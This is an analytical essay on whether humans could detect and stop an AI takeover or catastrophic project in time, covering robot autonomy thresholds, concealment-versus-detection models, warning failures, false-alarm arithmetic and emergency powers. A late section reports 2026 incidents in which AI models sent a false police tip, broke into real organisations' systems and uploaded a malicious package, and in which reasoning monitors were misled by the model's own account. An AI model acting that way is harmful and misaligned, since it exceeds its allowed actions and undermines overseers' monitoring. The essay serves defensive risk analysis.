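The more immediate difficulty is that nearly everyone who notices the robots may welcome them. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the head of the robotics federation credits a ten-year-old national strategy and describes a new one in which robots are meant to be an important driver of economic growth. The federation also expects robots to make up for a shortage of workers as populations age. These are good reasons to build robots, and an AI that wanted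 more robots could rely on them.

Even the effect on jobs could look reassuring at first. Binder expects that a rush to build automated factories might draw more people into factory work, because the machines that will replace them don't exist yet. A government that used employment figures to judge its dependence on AI would then be misled for several years.

Stopping would also put a country at a disadvantage. Binder argues that if one country banned the robots, the factories would go to another, which would soon have a larger industrial base and more weapons. He adds that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that citizens would lose influence if machines took both roles. A ruler with a robot workforce might therefore have less reason to listen to people who wanted to slow the build-up, whether or not any AI had aims of its own.

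The point of no return could pass during such a boom without any event to mark it. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, distinguishes three thresholds by asking what would happen to an industry's output if one side left:

- *Adequacy*: without people, the machines could still produce something.
- *Parity*: output would suffer more from losing the AIs than from losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left.

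People would lose their power to stop AI by walking out at roughly the point where machines reached adequacy across the industries that make and run it. But a company would see no reason to send everyone home when the machines could only just cope without them, so nobody would find out that this point had been reached. The company's output, staff and buildings might not change at all. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the system and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

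After losing the ability to strike, people might still be able to stop the AI by other means, such as cutting its power by force. That loss becomes the point of no return only when AI systems, or the people who control them, can also prevent such a shutdown.

### Telling ordinary automation from independence

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is the closest thing to a published alarm. It checks whether each of 12 indicators, mostly of the American economy, has moved outside its historical range. The lab currently classes two as strong evidence of AI-driven explosive growth, three as mild evidence and seven as neutral. One of the two strong indicators, capital's share of income, was already rising before recent AI. Overall, the lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

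Its most relevant indicator is the share of each dollar spent on a product that pays for capital instead of labour, counted across the whole supply chain. If the figure for electronics reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage. That figure has been flat or falling slightly. Theory gives good reason to watch it, since the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income.

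The figure could also mislead. Higher profits can raise capital's share without any new automation, and wages don't measure how much an industry depends on its workers. If an industry with a trillion dollars a year in sales depended on 10,000 people who earned $100,000 each, their pay would be only 0.1 percent of sales, but they could still stop the whole industry.

| What to watch | Ordinary automation | Growing independence | Latest reading |
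|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by humanoids | Shows, shops, carrying and sorting | Repairing power stations, chip plants and other robots | 13% of first-half 2026 shipments went to manufacturing |
| Who builds the robots | People, with specialised machines | Mostly robots, including repairs | Tesla and Figure AI plan production lines that use robots |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, down the supply chain | Changes slowly | Rises towards 100% | Flat or slightly falling |
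| Machinery's share of output | Follows demand for ordinary goods | Rises steeply | About 1% in the US; 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy |
| People needed to keep AI running | Tens of millions | Falls to thousands | Cotra's guess is tens of millions; no published count |

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes Tesla's and Figure AI's plans to have robots help build robots. Such plans matter more than total shipments, which also count robots in places like theme parks, because a robot that helps build robots takes over a job that humans do in robot production.

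The last row would be the most useful and is the least developed. Cotra wants somebody to map every step in making and powering AI, record which ones people still do, and track how many people could disappear without affecting it. If her forecast is right and the number of people needed falls from 20 million to 2,000 in ten years, it would halve about every nine months, so a yearly survey should pick up the trend. Strikes already provide some data, since they show how long a plant keeps running after its staff walk out. A chip plant that ran for a month with nobody inside, even for repairs, would be much stronger evidence of independence than another million robots.

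## Can AI shorten or hide the slow steps?

The construction times at Horinger and Willow Run show how long people took. A more capable planner might finish the same work sooner or leave fewer traces of it. How much sooner depends on what caused the delay.

Part of any delay comes from physical processes that planning alone doesn't speed up, such as cells dividing, chemicals reacting, concrete hardening and ships crossing oceans. Part comes from failure, since a new process seldom works the first time and each attempt usually has to finish before anyone can learn from it. The rest comes from human institutions, through permits, queues for equipment, hiring and arguments over money.

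Suppose a project needs n rounds of trials, one after another, each round takes t days, and institutions add q days of waiting. The project then takes about

n × t + q

days. With ten rounds of 14 days and 160 days of waiting, that is 300 days. An AI that needed only three rounds and halved the waiting would finish in 122. It couldn't shorten the 14 days unless it found a different process, and running several attempts at once would help only if none of them depended on another's result.

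Better intelligence therefore saves time mainly by reducing the number of rounds. It can also reduce institutional delay by preparing paperwork faster or persuading officials. An attacker can avoid some of that delay altogether, because they don't need the clinical trials or approval that a vaccine developer does. But working in secret adds other delays, because it takes time to find trustworthy people and to buy things without attracting attention.

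### How much faster could science and industry go?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits AI might bring. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He argues that five things would still limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

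Amodei guesses that such an AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take a certain time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

That is a tenfold speed-up for a whole field, and much of it comes from pursuing many independent discoveries at once. A single weapon or factory is closer to one chain of dependent steps, so it would probably speed up by less. Amodei also expects the limits to soften over time, for example if scientists learn to use cells in a dish for experiments that now need animals. A commenter on *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable, given how much more capable AI may become. That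 is a fair point about the long run, but it is no reason to expect a way round any particular bottleneck soon.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products and getting people to use them, which they expect to take decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, learned its games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each round of real driving safe before they could attempt a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter of the same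 name later applied the thesis even to AI that improves itself, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, the two decades mostly reflect how many examples current AI needs, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer trials. (Teenagers have already spent years learning how objects and people move, but an AI could also learn this before its first drive.) The group also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that AI could help cut red tape.

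This disagreement matters less for a small project than for a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that millions of organisations take a long time to change, which is a good reason to expect a robot workforce to take years. Slow adoption gives little protection against one laboratory or group, because a catastrophe might need only a single early adopter.

AI 2027 assumes a roughly threefold speed-up for heavy industry. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. American industry took about three years to convert to war production under human officials in the 1940s, so a superintelligent AI might manage a similar conversion in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of this. The forecast also assumes plentiful money, strong government support and special economic zones that suspend the normal regulations, so part of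 the time saved would come from removing institutional delay.

### Could an AI avoid factories altogether?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI could find a much shorter route. Living cells can copy themselves within hours from common materials, but relatively weak forces hold much of their machinery together. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI could design machines of similar size with strong chemical bonds throughout, making them tougher and more powerful than anything alive. If these machines could also copy themselves, the AI would need to make only the first batch. If every machine copied itself once a day, one machine would become about a trillion in 40 days, without anyone building a mine, factory or robot that outsiders could notice.

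Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair" in the *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their view that such an AI would find routes nobody can foresee is hard to refute, but using it to estimate how long any route would take is just as hard.

*grey goo is unlikely*, an online essay, finds problems with the ways a self-copying machine might improve on a living cell. For example, some 3D printers melt their material, but large temperature differences can't last at the scale of a cell. A machine made largely of a rare element would struggle to copy itself outside a controlled environment, and a shortage of iron already limits the growth of many algae and bacteria. These objections apply to machines that are supposed to outdo life, so they give no reason to worry less about engineered organisms, which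 already have everything they need to reproduce.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated one version of the claim. titotal, a physicist who simulates matter at this scale, also consulted the physicist Philip Moriarty about the experimental side. The experimental record matters because the dispute is largely about the number of trials. If an AI could work out nearly everything by calculation, the remaining laboratory work might take weeks and look like ordinary biochemistry. If it needed thousands of experiments in sequence, as sceptics expect, it would have to run a large research programme first, which would take time and leave traces.

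AI has got far in mathematics by reasoning alone, but mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), the journalist Peter Hall contrasts this with predictions about proteins, which researchers have to test by making the protein and trying it in a living system. Nobody has built a self-copying machine of the kind Yudkowsky describes, so we don't know how long the physical steps would take. Defenders can't rule out such a machine, but they shouldn't neglect slower and better-understood routes to catastrophe because of it.

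### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up bench work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. The experiments used a harmless virus to represent the stages of making a virus, and nobody taught either group how to do them.

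| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62). That range is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

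The results on partial progress are more favourable to AI. Its users did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture they succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Using AI would not make their cells divide faster, so this looks like the expected pattern, in which advice reduces the number of rounds of trial and error but doesn't shorten each round.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching. A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, 2026), used participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks to find another reason the AI group did so poorly. In one task, 12 of the 77 participants succeeded. The original results implied that 56 had planned it correctly and that most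 of them then failed at the bench. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and the models had often given wrong advice.

This raises the possible success rate for the hands-on part from 21 percent to 41 percent. Better models could also help more than the trial suggests, because several of the errors were in the AI's reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with today's models.

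It is also a poor guide to how long a whole project would take. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to buy equipment, set it up or combine the stages. Studies done entirely on computers leave out even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 10 people without a scientific background answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and had 47 people with scientific and programming experience do longer computer tasks. Such studies can measure AI's help with planning, but not with the work that accounts for most of the physical latency.

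### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories could reduce the need for both skill and staff. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made dozens of target materials in 17 days, although other chemists disputed whether any of them were new. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed more than 36,000 reactions in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of one way of making proteins by 40 percent. The robots ran thousands of reactions side by side, so the AI needed only six rounds of experiments. Neither project included a controlled comparison with human scientists using the same equipment, but the second shows how automation can replace a long series of small trials with a few large ones.

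Most scientists don't yet work this way. Hall describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said they had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

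We would expect such a backlog if AI speeds up thinking more than physical work. If planning takes up half of a 200-day project and an AI makes it instant, the project still takes 100 days. Further gains have to come from the physical half. Understanding failures better is one way to shorten it, because this saves repeat experiments even if people still do all the work by hand. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks that test how well AI interprets raw laboratory data. Progress on a test like this may be an earlier sign of shorter projects than the number of laboratory robots.

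### A model of the race between hiding and finding

AI could also make slow steps less visible, for example by replacing skilled staff who might otherwise reveal the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models how such changes might affect secret nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking about the problem, not as a forecast. It treats AI as a tool for governments and doesn't cover an AI with aims of its own.

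In the model, governments that want a secret bomb have an evasion score, which starts at 20, and the countries and agencies watching them have a detection score, which starts at 50. The Relative Advantage Index is

index = evasion − detection

so it starts at −30, and a positive value favours concealment. Evasion follows a smooth S-curve that rises quickly and levels off at 120, because companies improve general-purpose AI continuously. Detection rises in steps, because governments have usually improved it after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. In the standard case it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7. In a "moonshot" case, early investment adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and also makes detection respond more sharply to a lead.

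Allison and Herzog combine these two cases with three speeds of technical progress to get six scenarios. They assume that governments start one secret attempt every 20 years on average. In a further variant, attempts are up to four times as frequent when concealment is far ahead of detection. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Time for the technology to double | Standard detection | Moonshot | Standard, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
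|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment almost eliminates the risk when progress is slow, but barely changes it when progress is fastest, unless attempts also become more frequent. Allison and Herzog conclude that in a very fast race, governments would gain more by controlling the technology or by reducing other countries' reasons to want a bomb.

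The paper contains two equations for the chance of detection, and they have opposite signs. The first is

chance of detection = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × index))

which rises with the index. That is backwards, since a higher index means that concealment is gaining. The second,

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

falls as the index rises, as it should, and never drops below 10 percent. The published results appear to come from the second equation. For the slowest progress with standard detection, it gives about 0.16 undetected attempts in ten years, close to the 0.17 in the paper, while the first gives about 0.32. The mistake therefore seems to be in the printed formula and not in the simulations.

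The assumed values are a more serious weakness. Evasion can reach 120, but detection never exceeds 82, even in the moonshot case. At the fastest speed, evasion overtakes detection after about 13 months in the standard case and 17 months in the moonshot case, and stays ahead. If the moonshot's second upgrade raised detection to 130 instead of 72, the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.39 to about 0.07. Nobody knows whether evasion has a higher ceiling than detection, so the model can't show that investment in detection would fail.

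The model's estimate of the present chance of detection is also far too high. Allison and Herzog chose the 0.4 in the equations to match a target of 90 percent detection, but with an index of −30, the second equation gives a chance of about one in 180,000 of missing a programme, even though real programmes have stayed hidden for years. The model doesn't include warning time either, because it counts a programme as detected whether somebody finds it in its first month or its last.

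One result doesn't depend much on these choices. Allison and Herzog find that when evasion is improving quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large does. An upgrade that arrives when concealment is already far ahead of detection has little effect until it closes the gap.

### The four-step example at three times the speed

A threefold speed-up, like the one AI 2027 assumes for industry, greatly affects the hypothetical four-step project. The table keeps the 90-day response and the original chances of noticing each step.

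| | Chance that someone notices | Days remaining, original | All steps three times faster | Only purchasing and construction three times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 0.2 | 300 | 100 | 133 |
| Construction | 0.5 | 200 | 67 | 100 |
| Production | 0.6 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| Distribution | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Detection window | | 210 days | 10 days | 43 days |
| Chance of timely detection | | 60% | 20% | 60% |

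When every step is three times faster, the window for noticing the project in time to respond becomes 21 times shorter. Somebody still notices the project at some stage 98 percent of the time, but construction now becomes visible 67 days before the point of no return, too late for a 90-day response. Only purchasing can still be noticed early enough, and an agency that reviewed purchase records once a month could easily miss it.

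In the last column, natural rates keep production and distribution at their original pace. The project still finishes in less than half the original time, but construction stays inside the window, so the chance of timely detection doesn't fall. A slow growth stage or sea voyage near the end of a project is therefore especially useful to defenders, because it comes after the signs they need to act on.

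If AI halved the chances of noticing purchasing and construction, the chance of timely detection would fall from 60 percent to about 33 percent at the original speed, and to 10 percent if every step were also three times faster.

Defenders can use AI too. If their response also became three times faster, it would take 30 days, the window would be 70 days, and the chance of timely detection would return to 60 percent. A smaller improvement would be enough, since any response of 66 days or less brings construction back inside the window. If 30 of the original 90 days go to checking the sign and 60 to deciding and acting, an AI that did the checking in three days would cut the total to 63, even if deciding and acting took as long as before. Raising the chance of noticing purchasing from 0.2 to 0.6 would also restore the 60 percent without a faster response, though it would probably mean investigating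 many more innocent orders.

Some of these tools already exist. Allison and Herzog describe machine learning that helps distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes, and software that intelligence agencies use to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping data. The IAEA is also applying AI to remote monitoring. But new detection software may sit unused for years while agencies test it and governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrecy. Someone running a secret project can use a new AI model the day it comes out. Allison and Herzog therefore propose a joint programme in which governments, inspectors and technology companies would develop and deploy detection tools without the usual bureaucratic delays.

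## Would a warning be recognised and acted on in time?

Better detection tools shorten only part of the response to a threat. Somebody has to notice a sign, confirm that it is real, attribute it to whoever is behind it, decide what to do and then act. Everything after noticing counts as response time, so with T again as the time left when the sign first appears, a defence succeeds only when

delay in noticing + response time ≤ T

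In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States responded quickly to the Soviet missiles but took about five weeks to notice them. The first missiles reached Cuba in early September. Cloud and the fear of losing a plane kept American spy flights away from the launch sites for weeks, and one photographed them only on 14 October. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and nobody doubted whose they were. President Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th and announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. The navy had it in place on the 24th, ten days after the photographs were taken.

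Attribution can be difficult. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI spent years investigating a scientist it later cleared, and it named Bruce Ivins only in 2008. Attribution could be harder still in an AI scenario, because investigators might not know whether to look for a government, a small group or a piece of software, and each would require a different response.

### Why people miss visible signs

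Warnings are often missed because irrelevant or misleading evidence obscures them. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had enough evidence pointing to the attack, which she called *signals*, but far too much irrelevant or misleading evidence, which she called *noise*. In autumn 1941, for example, American codebreakers read a Japanese message asking the consulate in Honolulu to report where each warship was berthed in Pearl Harbor. The message looked like a plan for bombing after the attack, but at the time Japan was collecting information on ships in many other ports, and officials in Washington took the message to be part of that effort.

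People also misread much more direct signs on the morning of the attack. Two radar operators saw a large group of aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer they phoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. An American destroyer had already sunk a small submarine near the harbour entrance, but commanders waited for confirmation because earlier submarine reports had been false.

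Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned Hawaii that war might be close. The army commander there thought sabotage was the most likely danger and parked his aircraft close together so that soldiers could guard them, which made them easier to bomb. A general warning that AI has become dangerous could likewise lead people to guard against the wrong thing.

In 1973 Israel could see signs of an Egyptian attack for days, but its leaders didn't believe them until it was too late to mobilise fully. Egypt had massed troops that spring, and the Israeli army had called up some reservists at considerable cost, but no attack came. In early October Egypt massed troops again, under cover of an exercise. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had better long-range weapons, and interpreted what its soldiers could see across the Suez Canal to fit that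 belief. A well-placed source gave a definite warning only on the night before the war. Israel's plans assumed at least 48 hours to mobilise, but the government had about ten hours left by the time it acted on the warning.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) that such failures are inevitable. Leaders often have the evidence but disbelieve it, and most remedies create problems of their own. Making a warning system more sensitive produces more false alarms, and people then take its warnings less seriously. Betts's pessimism comes partly from the cases that historians study. A successful warning may lead the attacker to call off the attack, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. Israel's spring mobilisation may have been such a case, though there is little evidence that Egypt had firmly decided to attack then.

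Someone who wanted to raise the alarm about one new data centre would have to explain why it differed from hundreds of others, which is much the same difficulty the radar operators faced.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a screening test checks a million events, such as orders or shipments, and only one is part of a real threat. The test catches 99 percent of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events, which is better than most real tests. It still flags about 1,000 harmless events along with the real one, so each flag has roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of being the real threat.

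A second, equally accurate test of only the flagged events changes this completely, as long as its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Independent tests | Harmless events still flagged | Chance that the real threat is still flagged | Chance that a given flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 2 | About 1 | 98% | About 50% |
| 3 | About 0.001 | 97% | 99.9% |

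Each test multiplies the odds that a flag is real by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The second test costs only one percentage point of detection.

False alarms also use up time. If ten investigators each need a day per flag, 1,000 flags take 100 working days, or 20 weeks. The real warning could be anywhere in the queue, so on average they reach it after ten weeks. With only two flags left, they finish in a day. In the four-step example, a ten-week queue could use up most of the 90-day response time before anyone had made a decision.

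The benefit of a second test depends heavily on whether its false alarms are independent of the first's. Two DNA screening programs that use the same list of dangerous sequences will both wrongly flag the same vaccine laboratory. If the second test also flags 10 percent of the harmless events flagged by the first, 100 false alarms remain instead of one, and only about 1 percent of the events flagged by both tests are real threats.

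The United States built this kind of independence into its nuclear warning system. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars detect the missiles in flight. In November 1979, data from a training exercise caused screens in American command centres to show a large Soviet attack. Officers recognised the false alarm within minutes by checking the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, whereas a second display fed by the same data would have repeated the error.

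### Combining signs from different businesses

DNA orders, shipping records, power use data and reports from AI companies come from different businesses, so they could in principle serve as independent checks. A second flag adds most when the innocent explanation for the first wouldn't also explain it. A virologist may well order an unusual gene and ask an AI system detailed questions about viruses, so those two flags together are weaker evidence than two independent flags would be. Chip shipments and power use are a more useful pair for finding a hidden data centre, because many businesses use a lot of electricity but few of them also receive thousands of AI chips and have no known data centre. Power use reveals almost nothing about a pathogen, so a single danger score that combined all four kinds of record would add noise to most investigations.

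Waiting for two signs also lowers the chance of detection in time. In the four-step example with a 90-day response, a defender who acts on either purchasing or construction has a 60 percent chance of timely detection. One who waits for both has a 10 percent chance (0.2 × 0.5) and can't act until construction begins. The best solution is to match the response to the evidence. One sign is enough for a telephone call or a delayed delivery, but a raid should require at least two that don't share an explanation.

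Somebody also has to see both signs. In the Aum Shinrikyo case, no single office had all the evidence. The obvious remedy is to combine records in one database. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a programme to find terrorist plots in combined records of purchases, travel and communications. Congress ended its funding in 2003 after a public outcry. In 2008 the US National Research Council concluded that using data mining to identify terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal, partly because of false alarms.

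A database of who buys biological supplies and what they ask an AI would raise the same objections. It would expose many innocent people to suspicion and might discourage legitimate research, and a later government could use it for other purposes. Companies also have reasons to withhold data, since DNA orders can reveal a drug developer's plans and power readings can reveal an AI company's computing capacity. Even voluntary disclosures can be incomplete for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of affected organisations and some details of each case, partly because those organisations asked Anthropic to do so and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

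Compulsory reporting can also produce too many reports to read. American financial firms filed more than 4 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, under rules that penalise them for failing to report but seldom for reporting too much.

A narrower system would leave the records with each business. When one business flags a customer, an investigator with legal authority could ask the others specific questions about that customer. In the example, this would mean comparing records for about 1,000 people instead of a million. The narrower system would be slower than a central database, and it would miss a project whose signs were each too weak to trigger a flag. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since the central database would also have trouble telling such a project from ordinary business.

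### How long did an AI company take to notice its own AI's actions?

Outsiders can photograph a building, but usually only the developer can see what an AI system is doing on a computer network. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on how quickly developers notice this activity.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but did not prohibit submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

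It took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine to check and report it. The tip was in the police's own records the whole time. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. The spam filter prevented the harm without anyone recognising what had happened.

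Anthropic took even longer to notice more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| What Claude models did | When | When Anthropic noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a false tip to the police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 72 days |
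| Broke into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Broke into other outside systems | January 2026 | August | Six to eight months |

Most of that time passed because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

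The attacks lasted hours or days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent broke into several outside computers over five days on its way into the AI company Hugging Face. The runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's security system automatically removed it. A search that begins months later can help the victims repair the damage, but preventing that damage would have required a monitor that could step in while the model was working.

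The first search was quick, but it missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. A flag meant only that a model might have gone online. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 75 working years to review them all. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

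Using AI for the second check raises the problem of independence again. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident with the malicious package. The model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably in tests. These results are a good reason to have at least one check that doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it is doing.

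These delays are a poor estimate of how long Anthropic would take to notice an attempted takeover. The company says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, and the break-ins happened in tests without the safeguards on its public models. It has also added monitoring since then. But Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of the break-ins, and an AI that was trying to hide could stay unnoticed for longer. Anthropic also looked harder than it had to and published what it found, so other developers may look better in the public record than they are.

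For actions on computer networks, faster detection could probably save the most time. In the nuclear and chemical cases, governments often lost more time after they had good evidence than before.

### Plans, exercises and legal powers

The most direct study of emergency planning for a loss of control is RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). Somani, Friedman and colleagues examined situations in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to such a situation or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking.

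Without an agreed threshold for an emergency, deciding takes longer because officials have to argue about what counts as one while it is happening. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detection, established procedures for escalating a concern, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers. They also want containment measures that developers can apply quickly, since containment may fail once an AI has gained control of significant resources.

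In July 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues) proposed that the US government create an AI emergency response unit, staff a hotline with specialists, place resident inspectors inside AI companies and hold regular drills. It also suggested agreeing in advance on triggers for emergency plans. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some employees of an AI company are alarmed by a new system but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hotline would be a cheap way to fix the delay this causes.

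Exercises can reveal such gaps before a crisis. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested decisions at a higher level. But gaps can remain after an exercise finds them. The US health department's 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise simulated a flu pandemic spreading from China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge and expected shortages of protective equipment. COVID-19 exposed the same problems a few months later.

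A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. The false tip in Philadelphia was probably too minor to count under either set of rules, but even a one-day deadline could have saved only about eight of the 81 days. Shortening the 72 days before the company learned of the incident would take a duty to monitor.

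Powers to stop a system are patchier. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and to fine those that refuse, but it has to evaluate the risk first. A 1934 American law lets the president close or take over some communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war. Nobody has tested whether it covers a data centre running a dangerous model, and Congress hasn't passed a law for that purpose. The agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a form of self-policing. ABC News reported that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

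Agreeing on a trigger in advance can save the days that Kennedy spent deciding, but officials have to set it with false alarms in mind. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that acting would prevent and C the cost of acting on a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

After one test in the example, p is about 0.001, so acting makes sense only if the harm is more than about 1,000 times the cost. A one-day pause that costs $10 million would be worthwhile to prevent harm of more than about $10 billion, and a severe pandemic would do far more harm than that. The same reasoning wouldn't justify bombing the building, because a mistake could start a war. Triggers are therefore most useful for cheap, reversible steps, such as holding an order or disconnecting a model. People would also have to keep acting on them after many false alarms, and Israel's experience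 in 1973 is discouraging on that point.

### Would the risk of early detection deter anyone?

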